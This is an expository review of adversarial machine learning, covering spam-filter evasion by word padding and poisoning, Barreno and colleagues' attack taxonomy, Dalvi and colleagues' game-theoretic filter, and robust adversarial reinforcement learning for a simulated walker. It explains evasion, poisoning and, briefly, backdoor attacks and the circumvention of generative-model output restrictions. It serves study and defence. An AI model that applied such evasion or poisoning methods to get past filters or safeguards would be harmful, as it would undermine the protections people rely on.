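# Adversarial learning: attacks on classifiers and what they share with robust reinforcement learning

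## Classifiers, control policies and hostile data: the background

Adversarial learning is the study of learning systems that get part of their data from an opponent. The subject grew up around spam filters, where the opponent is a spammer who rewrites a blocked advertisement until it passes. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu automated the rewriting. They took a short, real advertisement for spyware removal that two filters recognised as spam, and padded it with random common English words, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 50 extra words, the filter SpamBayes still labelled 16 versions as spam and returned "unsure" for the other 984. With 100 extra words, it passed 943 as legitimate mail. The other filter, CRM114, passed none, even with 400 extra words. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming reports the objection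 that the test messages carried very little header information, which most such filters use.

Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot with six motorised joints, and a learning program teaches it to walk by trial and error. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) adds an opponent, a second learning program that controls forces on the robot's feet and is rewarded only when the robot does badly. The opponent learns to push when the robot is least able to recover, whereas random pushes would mostly come at harmless moments.

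In both cases a learner did well on its training data, and then someone or something selected its next inputs because they were likely to make it fail. Its average performance on ordinary mail or undisturbed ground is a poor predictor of its performance on those inputs. The spammer is a person who wants sales and loses some with every irrelevant word that dilutes the pitch. The pushes on Walker2D don't come from a real opponent. Pinto and colleagues used them to represent all the ways in which a real floor or a real robot's weight might differ from the simulator's. Both opponents are *adversaries*, meaning players in a model who make the outcome worse for the learner. An *attacker* is an adversary that is a real agent with a goal.

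### Classifiers

A classifier is a function that labels each input using a list of measurements called features. For an email, feature *i* might be 1 if the message contains word *i* of some vocabulary and 0 if it does not. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call such a list an instance, *x*, and write *c*(*x*) for its label, which is 1 if the classifier labels the instance malicious (positive) and 0 if it labels the instance legitimate (negative). A spam message that gets through is a negative instance, because these terms describe the label the classifier assigns and not the true class.

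A linear classifier has one weight for each feature and a single threshold *T*. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and labels the instance positive if the sum exceeds the threshold:

*w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *T*

Each word therefore moves the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains.

Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, does not look linear at first. It counts how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses those counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other within each class. That assumption turns the probability of a whole message into a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give the result, with +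 for malicious and − for innocent:

log [P(+|*x*) / P(−|*x*)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σᵢ log [P(*x*ᵢ|+) / P(*x*ᵢ|−)]

When a feature can only be 0 or 1, its term in the sum can be written as a constant plus a weight times *x*ᵢ. Moving the constants into the threshold *T* leaves a linear classifier. The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If losing a legitimate message is much worse than reading a spam, *T* goes up.

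A spammer can get past a filter that scores only the words present by adding words common in legitimate mail. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is zero and "spyware" is twenty times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so that it adds ln 20, or about 3.0. Suppose also that "meeting" is eight times as common in legitimate mail (−2.1) and "thanks" five times as common (−1.6). A message whose only scoring word is "spyware" gets 3.0 and is marked as spam. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.9, which is still spam. Adding "thanks" as well lowers it to −0.7, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, an essay by the programmer who did much to popularise these filters, observed that the only ways past them are to use more good words or fewer bad ones, which holds as long as the weights are fixed.

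### Stationarity, and how an opponent breaks it

Most learning from examples rests on stationarity, the assumption that the training data and later data come from the same probability distribution. If that holds, a developer can set aside part of the data, measure the classifier's error on it, and expect about the same error in use.

The assumption that new data will resemble the training data also shapes what the classifier learns. Biggio and Roli point out in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, that a learning algorithm can assign arbitrary labels to regions with hardly any training data while barely increasing its training error. These labels do little harm as long as the assumption holds, because few inputs land in those regions, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that do.

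Distributions change for many innocent reasons, and some learning methods track "concept drift", the gradual change of data over time. Dalvi and colleagues argue that spam should not be treated as concept drift, because these methods let the data change with time but not as a function of the classifier. The distinction seems right. Mail about tax returns peaks at the same time of year whichever filter a company installs. The mail that spammers have reason to send, however, depends on the filter they face, because padding that defeats one filter may do nothing to another, as with SpamBayes and CRM114.

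Image spam followed the same pattern, as Biggio and Roli recount. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. Developers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the pictures so that the extraction failed, and developers turned to classifiers that use visual features. Training a filter on old spam has limited value when spammers keep adapting. When Wittel and Wu added their original, unpadded advertisement to SpamBayes's training data, the number of 100-word versions that passed fell only from 943 to 735.

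### Policies and decision processes

A robot's controller chooses actions, and the standard model for that is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*;
- a transition rule P(*s*′|*s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for each step;
- a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, and a distribution of starting states.

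"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Walker2D, the state is 17 numbers giving the angles and velocities of the joints, the actions drive the six motors, and the reward grows with forward progress.

A policy, π, is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the reward that the policy collects over an episode, with later rewards discounted: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. Since chance enters into most episodes, researchers work with the expected return. The value function *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* onward if the agent follows π. It satisfies a recursion that many of the methods in this field use:

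*V*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

In words, a state is worth the reward of the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads.

The recursion also shows why one bad moment can do much more harm to a policy than to a classifier. A spam filter's mistake usually affects only one message. But take a simplified walker that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and nothing after a fall, with γ = 0.99. Its return is 100 if it never falls, but about 9.6 if a push brings it down after ten steps. Nearly all of the loss is future reward that the walker can no longer earn.

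This is because a policy's action helps determine its next input. The transition rule depends on the action *a*, so a clumsy step leaves the robot in an awkward posture from which the policy must then act. A classifier's label ordinarily does not affect its next input. Dalvi and colleagues call classification "stateless", meaning that the label given to one email does not affect which email comes next.

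One exception is a filter that retrains on its own verdicts, because each label alters the filter that will judge later messages. Another is an attacker who can find out the verdicts, as Graham-Cumming showed in a 2004 talk on beating an adaptive filter. He padded short spam messages with random words and sent 10,000 of them to a single user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. A second filter learned from these notifications which words had helped, and Graham-Cumming ended up with a small set of words that could get a spam through. Without this feedback, random words had got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. Blocking remote images stops the attack. Past labels shaped future inputs in his experiment only because an attacker used the labels to choose the inputs. In a decision process, the environment's own dynamics link past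 actions to future inputs, even when nobody is attacking.

### Games and their equilibria

When the data depend on the learner, its designer faces a game, meaning that the result of each side's choice depends on what the other side chooses. The table below gives an invented example. A mail operator either relies on a filter alone or also pays staff to review suspicious messages. A spammer either sends spam or stays away. Each cell lists the operator's payoff first and the spammer's second.

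| | Spammer sends | Spammer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter alone** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Filter and staff review** | 1, −1 | 3, 0 |

Staff are a modest expense when there is little spam and a large one when there is a lot, but they catch all of it, so the spammer loses the cost of sending it.

A best response is a player's optimal choice when the other player's choice is fixed. The operator's best response is the filter alone in either column, since 2 is greater than 1 and 4 is greater than 3. The spammer's best response is to send when facing the filter alone and to stay away when facing the staff.

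In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. This game has exactly one, in which the operator uses only the filter, the spammer sends, and the operator gets a payoff of 2.

A Stackelberg equilibrium adds an order of play. A leader commits to a choice, a follower observes it and makes a best response, and the leader chooses its commitment by anticipating that response. If the operator can commit to staff review, the spammer stays away and the operator's payoff is 3. The commitment must be binding, because once the spammer has gone, the operator would rather dismiss the staff. The operator does even better by committing to review on slightly more than half of all days, chosen unpredictably. Spamming then loses on average, and the operator's average payoff rises to almost 3.5.

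Under minimax reasoning, the operator ignores the spammer's motives and chooses the option with the best worst-case payoff. This is the filter alone, whose worst case is 2, compared with 1 for staff review. The staff's deterrent effect doesn't count, because the worst case assumes an opponent who sends spam even at a loss.

That assumption is exactly right in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the spammer's payoffs in the table were the negatives of the operator's, the spammer would send in either row. Nash, Stackelberg and minimax would then all lead to the same cell, and the operator would get 2 with or without a commitment. In any finite zero-sum game, the three give the same value, provided the players may randomise.

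Whether a real problem is zero-sum is therefore worth asking before anyone computes a worst case. The spam game of Dalvi and colleagues is not. Their spammer pays for each change to a message, and their classifier pays to measure features, and neither expense is income for the other side. Pinto and colleagues do use a zero-sum game, of the kind known as a zero-sum Markov game: a decision process in which two players act at every step, both actions enter the transition rule, and one player's reward is the other's loss. For policies μ (the robot's) and ν (the adversary's), with *R* as the robot's expected return, they rely on earlier proofs that the order of play makes no difference at equilibrium:

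max over μ of min over ν of *R*(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of *R*(μ, ν)

Friction has no objectives, so treating it as a robot's zero-sum opponent is a cautious design choice, which control engineers had already made in robust control. In spam filtering, the zero-sum form assumes that spammers gain exactly what the filter loses, which may be false. Biggio and Roli similarly object that the objectives in game models of attackers may not match those of real attackers.

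### Dates

Graham-Cumming spoke at MIT's Spam Conference in January 2004, and Dalvi and colleagues published their game that August. Lowd and Meek's paper on attackers who query a classifier followed in 2005. In 2007, the NIPS (now NeurIPS) workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* brought security and machine-learning researchers together. That effort led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in November 2010, with an editorial by Laskov and Lippmann, *Machine learning in adversarial environments*. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues, who were trying to understand what deep networks learn, independently found that changes almost invisible to a person could make such a network mislabel an image. Their paper circulated from late 2013 and appeared at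 a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli complain that 2014 is often taken for the start of the field. From 2017 on, researchers used the same kind of attack against deep policies, the neural networks that choose actions in games and simulated robots.

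## What an attacker wants, knows and can do

CRM114 blocked every padded message in Wittel and Wu's test, but the padding was only common words chosen at random. A spammer who could read the filter's word counts, or get his own mail into its training data, might have done much better. A claim that a filter is secure therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how hard those changes are to make. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sets out such a model for learning systems in general and uses it to classify the attacks then known.

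### The parts of a threat model

Barreno and colleagues derive the attacker's goals from the defender's. The defender wants integrity, which means the filter keeps attackers away from whatever it protects, and availability, which means the filter lets normal business continue. Spam or a virus that gets through (a false negative) damages integrity, while a legitimate message that the filter blocks (a false positive) damages availability. Some attackers want false positives. A dishonest merchant might try to make a rival's intrusion detector block the rival's customers.

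An attacker may know the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and often some or all of the training data, perhaps from eavesdropping on the network while the learner was collecting it. They prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is customary in computer security. Dalvi and colleagues go further and let each side know all of the other's parameters. Lowd and Meek consider perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and study an attacker who has to learn about it.

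Assuming that an attacker knows a lot is useful to a defender who wants a guarantee, but it is a poor guide to everyday attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple edits such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

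Capability is what the attacker can change. Barreno and colleagues usually let the attacker create any instance at all, but they list restrictions that apply in practice. If people label the training data by hand, the attacker can't choose the labels. Routers may alter an attacker's data packets on the way or deliver them in a different order. When the attacker can reach the training data, the share under his control matters a great deal, and Barreno and colleagues report an exact result by Kearns and Li. Suppose the learner has to get its error rate down to ε, and the attacker has complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from succeeding if

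β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10%, that is one example in eleven.

Cost has two meanings here. The cost function of Barreno and colleagues puts a price on outcomes: it assigns a number to each combination of an instance, its true label and the label that the classifier gives it. But altering a message has a price too, and Lowd and Meek write its simplest form as

*a*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|

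where *x*ᵃ is the message that the attacker would ideally send and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. If each added word costs 1, then padding the "spyware" message with "meeting" and "thanks" costs 2. A spammer in the game of Dalvi and colleagues compares this expense with the gain from getting through, and leaves the message alone if the expense is greater. A threat model that ignores the price of changes can therefore exaggerate the danger, because a message that evades the filter may exist without being worth sending.

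In Wittel and Wu's simple threat model, a spammer wants to get one advertisement past a filter. He knows a list of common English words but nothing about the filter's weights. He can add words to the message but can't change the training data, and each added word weakens his pitch somewhat.

### Three axes and eight classes

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes:

- Influence. A *causative* attack changes the training data. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and exploits the errors of the finished classifier.
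- Security violation. An *integrity* attack gets malicious instances through. An *availability* attack denies service, usually by making the classifier block legitimate instances.
- Specificity. A *targeted* attack aims at one particular instance, and an *indiscriminate* attack at a wide class of them.

Most later authors call causative attacks poisoning, and evasion is the main kind of exploratory attack. The three axes have two options each, which gives eight classes of attack, although Barreno and colleagues regard the axes, especially specificity, as matters of degree. All their examples concern a spam filter that learns from the words in messages.

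| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative integrity** | Mistrain the filter to pass one planned spam | Mistrain it to pass any one of many variants |
| **Causative availability** | Mistrain the filter to block one legitimate message | Mistrain it to block legitimate mail in general |
| **Exploratory integrity** | Disguise one chosen spam | Disguise whichever spam gets through most easily |
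| **Exploratory availability** | Flood one person's inbox with replies | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the causative integrity attack, the spammer sends mail that trains the filter to pass a later campaign. He plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail that says "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words are present. If the filter retrains on the harmless message labelled as legitimate, it learns to pass the sales pitch. The attack fails if the filter doesn't retrain before the campaign begins, and it is harder with a pitch that contains a word like "Viagra", which is very strong evidence of spam. It is easier for a spammer who has many variants of his pitch than for one committed to a single text, because only one variant has to get through.

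In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends obvious spam that also contains many words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail. An attacker who can guess the wording of a particular message, such as an order sent to a competitor, can target that message alone. An attacker who makes the filter block enough legitimate mail of all kinds may lead the user to turn it off, which lets all spam through. Nelson and colleagues carried out both versions against SpamBayes.

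Exploratory integrity attacks, such as Wittel and Wu's padding, are the familiar kind. Others of this kind replace suspicious words with misspellings or rarer synonyms. A spammer who doesn't need to send a particular text can try several campaigns and keep the one that gets past the filter, but making many attempts may attract attention.

An example of an exploratory availability attack is a spam campaign that gives the victim's address as the sender. The victim then gets so many bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints that they can't find their real mail. This example fits its class badly because the filter makes no mistake, since none of the replies is spam, and because the attack affects the whole inbox and can't aim at one message. Barreno and colleagues concede that attacks of this class on the learning part of a system are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who wants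 to deny service and has no access to training will find easier ways. They mention the possibility of sending many emails with pictures, so that a filter that analyses images falls behind. Researchers have since pursued this idea. Vassilev and colleagues list "energy-latency" attacks on neural networks, which use up a system's time or power and require only the ability to submit inputs.

### How the axes determine the game

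Barreno and colleagues also describe each attack as a game between defender and attacker. The exploratory version goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A*ᴇ for producing the data that the classifier will face in use.
3. Nature supplies training data *X* from a fixed distribution *P*ᴛ, and the algorithm turns them into a classifier, *f* = *H*(*X*).
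4. The attacker's procedure produces a distribution *P*ᴇ = *A*ᴇ(*X*, *f*), from which the evaluation data *E* come.
5. The cost is the sum of *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*) over all instances *x* in *E*, where *y* is the true label.

At step 2 of the causative game, the attacker chooses an additional procedure, *A*ᴛ, which determines *P*ᴛ. Influence therefore determines whether the attacker can only respond to *f*, as in the exploratory game, or can also help shape it. In both games, the defender commits to an algorithm before the attacker moves, like the leader in a Stackelberg game.

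The other two axes shape the cost function *C*. An integrity attack concentrates the defender's cost on malicious instances that pass, and an availability attack concentrates it on legitimate instances that the classifier blocks. A targeted attack puts a high cost on a few instances, and an indiscriminate one spreads the cost widely. Someone who monitors only a filter's overall error rate can therefore miss a targeted attack. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 legitimate messages and an attacker makes it block one invitation to bid for a large contract. The false positive rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody will notice, but that one error may do more harm than hundreds of ordinary ones.

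In the game, the attacker's knowledge is however much of *X* and *f* the procedure *A*ᴇ may use, and it may include the answers to membership queries. His capability is the range of distributions that his procedures can produce. The game has no separate penalty for altering a message, because *C* depends on the instance that arrives and not on the one the attacker started from. Barreno and colleagues treat the game as roughly zero-sum for simplicity, though they say that their arguments extend to other cost functions. When the two sides play repeatedly, as they usually do in spam filtering, each sees what happened in earlier rounds and tries to minimise its total cost.

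### Do limits on the attacker make the problem tractable?

In their 2010 editorial, Laskov and Lippmann claim that constraints on how adversaries can manipulate training and test data make problems in this area tractable. An attacker who wrote all of the training data could teach a filter almost anything, which would leave little to study. Kearns and Li's threshold supports the claim because it is tight for some classes of learners, meaning that an attacker needs at least that share of the data to prevent learning.

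The special issue contained four papers. Barreno and colleagues supplied the taxonomy, and each of the others dealt with a particular kind of manipulation. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao designed classifiers that tolerate deleted or corrupted features. Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo tackled web spam, meaning pages built to get an undeserved rank from search engines, with methods that use the graph of links between pages as well as their content. Links are a promising kind of evidence because a spammer writes his own pages but has much less say over which honest sites link to them. (Readers who follow up the editorial's references should know that its list swaps the venues of two papers from 2005 by Lowd and Meek. *Adversarial Learning* appeared at the data-mining conference KDD, and *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* at the email conference CEAS.)

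The remaining paper is the best test of the editorial's claim. *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009) studies the code that intruders inject into a running program to take control of it. A polymorphic engine automatically rewrites such code into variants that look different but do the same thing. Typically it encrypts the harmful part with a new key for each copy and puts a short decoding routine in front, so the encrypted part has no fixed pattern to search for. A detector might look for the decoding routine instead, which can't be encrypted because the computer has to run it first. But the engine can vary the routine as well. If a hypothetical routine has ten steps and the engine can write each step in eight equivalent ways, there are 8¹⁰ versions, more than a billion.

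The technical-report version, *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode for Signature Detection*, examines these decoding routines and concludes that modelling the class of self-modifying code is likely intractable. Even a strict constraint on the attacker doesn't necessarily make the problem tractable. Here the code must still run and do its job, but that leaves him too many options for any short description to cover.

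A defender can model normal traffic instead of attacks and flag whatever doesn't fit. Attackers respond by "blending", or shaping an attack so that its statistics match those of normal traffic. Song and colleagues report that real exploits were already using encryption and blending to get past detectors. But a blended attack has to run while resembling the traffic of the network it enters, and the defender can make that resemblance harder to achieve. Barreno and colleagues describe a detector, Anagram, that models sequences of bytes, typically three to seven long, whereas simpler detectors count single bytes. Anagram also tests randomly chosen parts of each packet, so the attacker has to make every part look normal.

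Later work on constraints supports both sides. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies which found that attack methods developed for images can't be used there without changes, because they produce inputs that real network traffic could not. In both studies, the researchers then built attacks that respect the constraints. Laskov and Lippmann's claim therefore seems right when the defender measures something that the attacker can't easily vary, which has to be checked for each application.

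The editorial left several questions to future research: how to predict the arms races that adversarial learning creates, how to defend a system over the long term, and how to process training data on the scale of the internet. In *CfP*, the issue's call for papers, Laskov (2008) had also asked how much effort an adversary needs to reach a given goal. Researchers have made the least visible progress on predicting arms races. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them. In one study they cite, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences.

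### Attackers, noise, shift and drift

Data can also cause problems when nobody is attacking. Noise consists of random errors, such as a mistyped word or a wrong label. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on, as when a hospital installs a filter trained on a bank's mail.

Random noise typically changes a classifier's score less than an attack of the same size, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a linear filter gives half of all words a weight of +0.1 and the other half −0.1. A hundred words added at random typically move the score by about 1, in either direction. A hundred words chosen from the negative half lower it by 10. A filter that easily tolerates noise can therefore still fail against an attacker who makes the same number of changes.

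An attack depends on the classifier, whereas shift and concept drift don't, a distinction that Dalvi and colleagues drew for drift. All three can be equally large and harmful. In the notation of Barreno and colleagues, shift means that *P*ᴇ differs from *P*ᴛ, and drift means that *P*ᴇ changes with time, but *P*ᴇ doesn't depend on *f* in either case. With an attacker, *P*ᴇ = *A*ᴇ(*X*, *f*), so the data change when *f* changes. A filter retrained on recent mail after a shift has caught up, but an attacker can target the retrained filter next.

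To count as an attacker, someone must send data that depends on the classifier and must gain from the classifier's errors. The editor of a shop's newsletter who finds that filters block any mail containing "free" will stop using the word, so her messages depend on the classifier, just as a spammer's do. But she and the filter's owner both want her mail labelled as legitimate, which it is, and Barreno and colleagues note that two parties with aligned goals would not be adversaries. A spammer who sends the same text for years, whatever the filters do, gains from their errors but leaves the data stationary, so ordinary training can deal with him.

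Dalvi and colleagues assume that only malicious instances can change. This is convenient, but it leaves out how honest senders who adapt can harm other honest senders, even without an attacker. Suppose "free" occurs in 5% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so that naive Bayes gives it a weight of ln 5, or about 1.6. If honest senders learn to avoid the word until it occurs in only 0.25% of their mail, a retrained filter gives it a weight of ln 20, or about 3.0. The few honest people who still write "free" are now more likely to lose their messages. Honest senders' need to adapt also complicates defence by secrecy. Barreno and colleagues mention that some mail systems no longer send bounce messages, to deny spammers feedback. Without a bounce, an honest sender whose mail is blocked has no way of learning what to change.

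The pushes on Walker2D have the opposite problem. They represent distribution shift, but the opponent that applies them adapts to the robot's policy, whereas a real floor is the same whichever policy the robot runs. This training therefore prepares the robot for harsher conditions than it will meet.

### The vocabulary since 2010

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage of learning corresponds to the earlier category of influence. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish training-time attacks, which they call poisoning, from deployment-time attacks such as evasion. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages. The attacker plants training examples that teach the classifier to react to some pattern, then adds that pattern to the inputs he wants misclassified. The causative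 game of 2010 already allowed for this, since its attacker chooses both *A*ᴛ and *A*ᴇ.

Integrity and availability also remain, with privacy as a third kind of violation. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model itself. Barreno and colleagues had raised this possibility in their closing discussion, noting that how a spam filter treats certain words may reveal what its users write about. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which an attacker gets around the restrictions a developer has put on a model's outputs.

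The meaning of integrity has widened since 2010, when Barreno and colleagues used it for attacks in which malicious instances pass as legitimate. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues extends it to any interference that makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants. Some attacks are therefore classified differently. If an attacker poisons a filter so that it blocks one competitor's message, Barreno and colleagues class this as a targeted availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an integrity violation, because they reserve availability poisoning for attacks that degrade the whole model.

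Specificity is therefore no longer an independent axis, and "targeted", its main term, now has two meanings. In poisoning, it still means aimed at a few chosen instances. In evasion, it means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives, for example by making it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. With only two labels, as in a spam filter, this distinction disappears because each input has only one wrong label.

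The NIST scheme treats the attacker's knowledge as a separate dimension, whereas Barreno and colleagues treated it as part of the threat model and not as an axis. In white-box attacks the attacker has full knowledge of the system, in gray-box attacks partial knowledge, and in black-box attacks perhaps only the system's answers to queries. The scheme has no dimension for the attacker's cost. Research on evasion represents cost mostly as a budget, a limit on how far the altered input may lie from the original. For images, the limit is usually meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. Changing a pixel costs the attacker nothing, whereas each word a spammer adds loses some sales.

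## Training a classifier against an opponent who responds

Once a designer specifies what an attacker wants and knows, and how much effort each possible attack takes, the designer can compute the attacker's next move. Dalvi and colleagues did this for spam in 2004. They worked out the easiest way to disguise each message from a naive Bayes filter, then changed the filter to account for those disguises.

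### The game of 2004

The classifier pays *V*ᵢ to measure feature *i*, and receives a utility *U*ᴄ(*ŷ*, *y*) when it gives the label *ŷ* to an instance whose true class is *y*. The attacker pays *W*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) to change feature *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ′, and receives *U*ᴀ(*ŷ*, *y*). If he sends *A*(*x*) in place of *x*, and the classifier labels it *C*(*A*(*x*)), the two players' expected utilities are

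*U*ᴄ = E[*U*ᴄ(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − cost of the features measured]

*U*ᴀ = E[*U*ᴀ(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))]

where *W* is the total price of the changes.

Dalvi and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium between designer and attacker exists if every change to a message either lowers the attacker's payoff by the same amount or is impossible. Finding it, however, requires the exact probability of every possible message. The computation is generally infeasible, since ten yes-or-no features already allow 1,024 messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues therefore fix the order of moves. The designer trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the attacker plays a best response to it, and the designer plays a best response to that attack.

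For the attacker's move, recall that naive Bayes blocks a message when its log odds of being spam exceed a threshold *T*. The utilities determine the threshold:

*T* = log [(*U*ᴄ(−,−) − *U*ᴄ(+,−)) / (*U*ᴄ(+,+) − *U*ᴄ(−,+))]

The gap of a blocked message is the amount by which its log odds exceed *T*. Each change to a feature lowers the log odds by a known amount and has a known cost, so the attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that lowers the log odds by at least the gap, with at most one new value per feature. Dalvi and colleagues call this set the minimum cost camouflage. The attacker uses it only if it costs less than he gains from getting the message through.

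This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of different weights and values into a limited space. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Rounding the log odds to whole steps makes it manageable, because a program can then find the lowest-cost way to close a gap of a given size with the first *i* features by looking up its answers for the first *i* − 1. If the attacker can only add words, and every word has the same cost, the attacker can add the most innocent-looking words first.

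For the designer's reply, only one of the probabilities in naive Bayes needs to change, because legitimate senders do not react and the share of spam stays the same. The new probability of seeing message *x*′ in spam is the sum over all the originals that the attacker would turn into *x*′:

*P*ᴀ(*x*′|+) = Σ P(*x*|+), over all *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′

The adjusted filter puts *P*ᴀ(*x*′|+) in place of P(*x*′|+) and keeps the threshold. Listing all the originals could take very long, so Dalvi and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the sum. In their experiments the lower bound, which needs only originals that differ from *x*′ in a single feature, worked well enough. (Anyone who implements the filter should know that the published pseudocode has a misprint. In the utility of blocking a message, it uses *U*ᴄ(−,+), the utility of missing a spam, where the definition requires *U*ᴄ(+,−),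 the utility of blocking a legitimate message.)

### One message by hand

Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that a filter looks for three words, with these invented frequencies:

| | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| **"spyware"** | 80% | 4% |
| **"meeting"** | 5% | 40% |
| **"thanks"** | 10% | 50% |

A correct label is worth 1 to the operator, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The formula for the threshold gives (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter blocks a message if it is more than 5.5 times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail. The spammer gains 20 for each message delivered and loses 1 for each word he adds, but he can't remove the word "spyware" because it names the product he sells.

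Messages that contain "spyware" and neither of the other words make up 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 68.4% of spam and 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2% of legitimate mail. The ratio is 57, so the filter blocks them. Adding "thanks" reduces the ratio to 6.3, which is still just high enough for the filter to block the message. Adding "meeting" instead reduces it to 4.5, which gets the message through, so the spammer needs to add only that word and makes a profit of 19. The only other spam that the filter blocks contains "spyware" and "thanks", and adding "meeting" gets that through as well, so all spam now reaches the inbox.

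The designer then recalculates how common each combination of words is in spam. Counting the disguised messages, the share of spam with "spyware" and "meeting" rises from 3.6% to 72%, compared with 0.8% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 90. For messages with all three words, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 10. The adjusted filter blocks both kinds of message. It catches 80% of spam, more than the 76% that naive Bayes caught before the attack. But it passes a message with "spyware" alone, since a spammer who behaves as predicted never sends one.

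### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of email. One, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each message delivered and used one of three attacks: adding words at a loss of 1 point per word, adding words at a loss of 0.1 points per character, or replacing words with synonyms from a lexical database at a loss of 1 point per word. When the classifier lost 10 points for blocking a legitimate message, its errors on Ling-Spam were as follows.

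| Attack | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: legitimate mail blocked | Adjusted filter: spam missed | Adjusted filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| **Words added, priced per word** | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| **Words added, priced by length** | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| **Synonyms** | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated naive Bayes completely, and the adjustment undid the damage. The adjusted filter also blocked less legitimate mail than naive Bayes had because, as in the example, spammers no longer send spam in its plain form, so the filter can safely let through legitimate mail that resembles it. Raising the penalty for blocked legitimate mail to 1,000 made both filters more lenient but did not change the pattern. Using synonyms was harder to counter, although it did less damage to naive Bayes.

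These results come from ideal conditions, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the adjusted filter assumed, down to the penalty for changing a word. The experiments also did not test the model's penalty for measuring features, because a filter can read the words of an email with almost no effort.

### Three premises

Both players in the game know everything about each other, including the trained filter. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice but think it plausible that each side can make a rough guess. In the three-word example, a rough guess is not good enough, because a spammer who knows less can get more mail through. Suppose the spammer misjudges the weights and adds only "thanks". Naive Bayes would have blocked the message, but the adjusted filter passes it because the designer calculated that such spam would also contain "meeting". A real spammer usually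 has to discover what the filter does, for instance by sending test messages, which the next section examines.

The designer also has to know how much it costs the attacker to alter a message. If adding one more word costs a spammer more than he earns from a delivered message, he will send his advertisements undisguised, and the adjusted filter will pass them. The cost of a word includes the sales it loses, which filter operators cannot observe and which probably differ from one spammer to the next.

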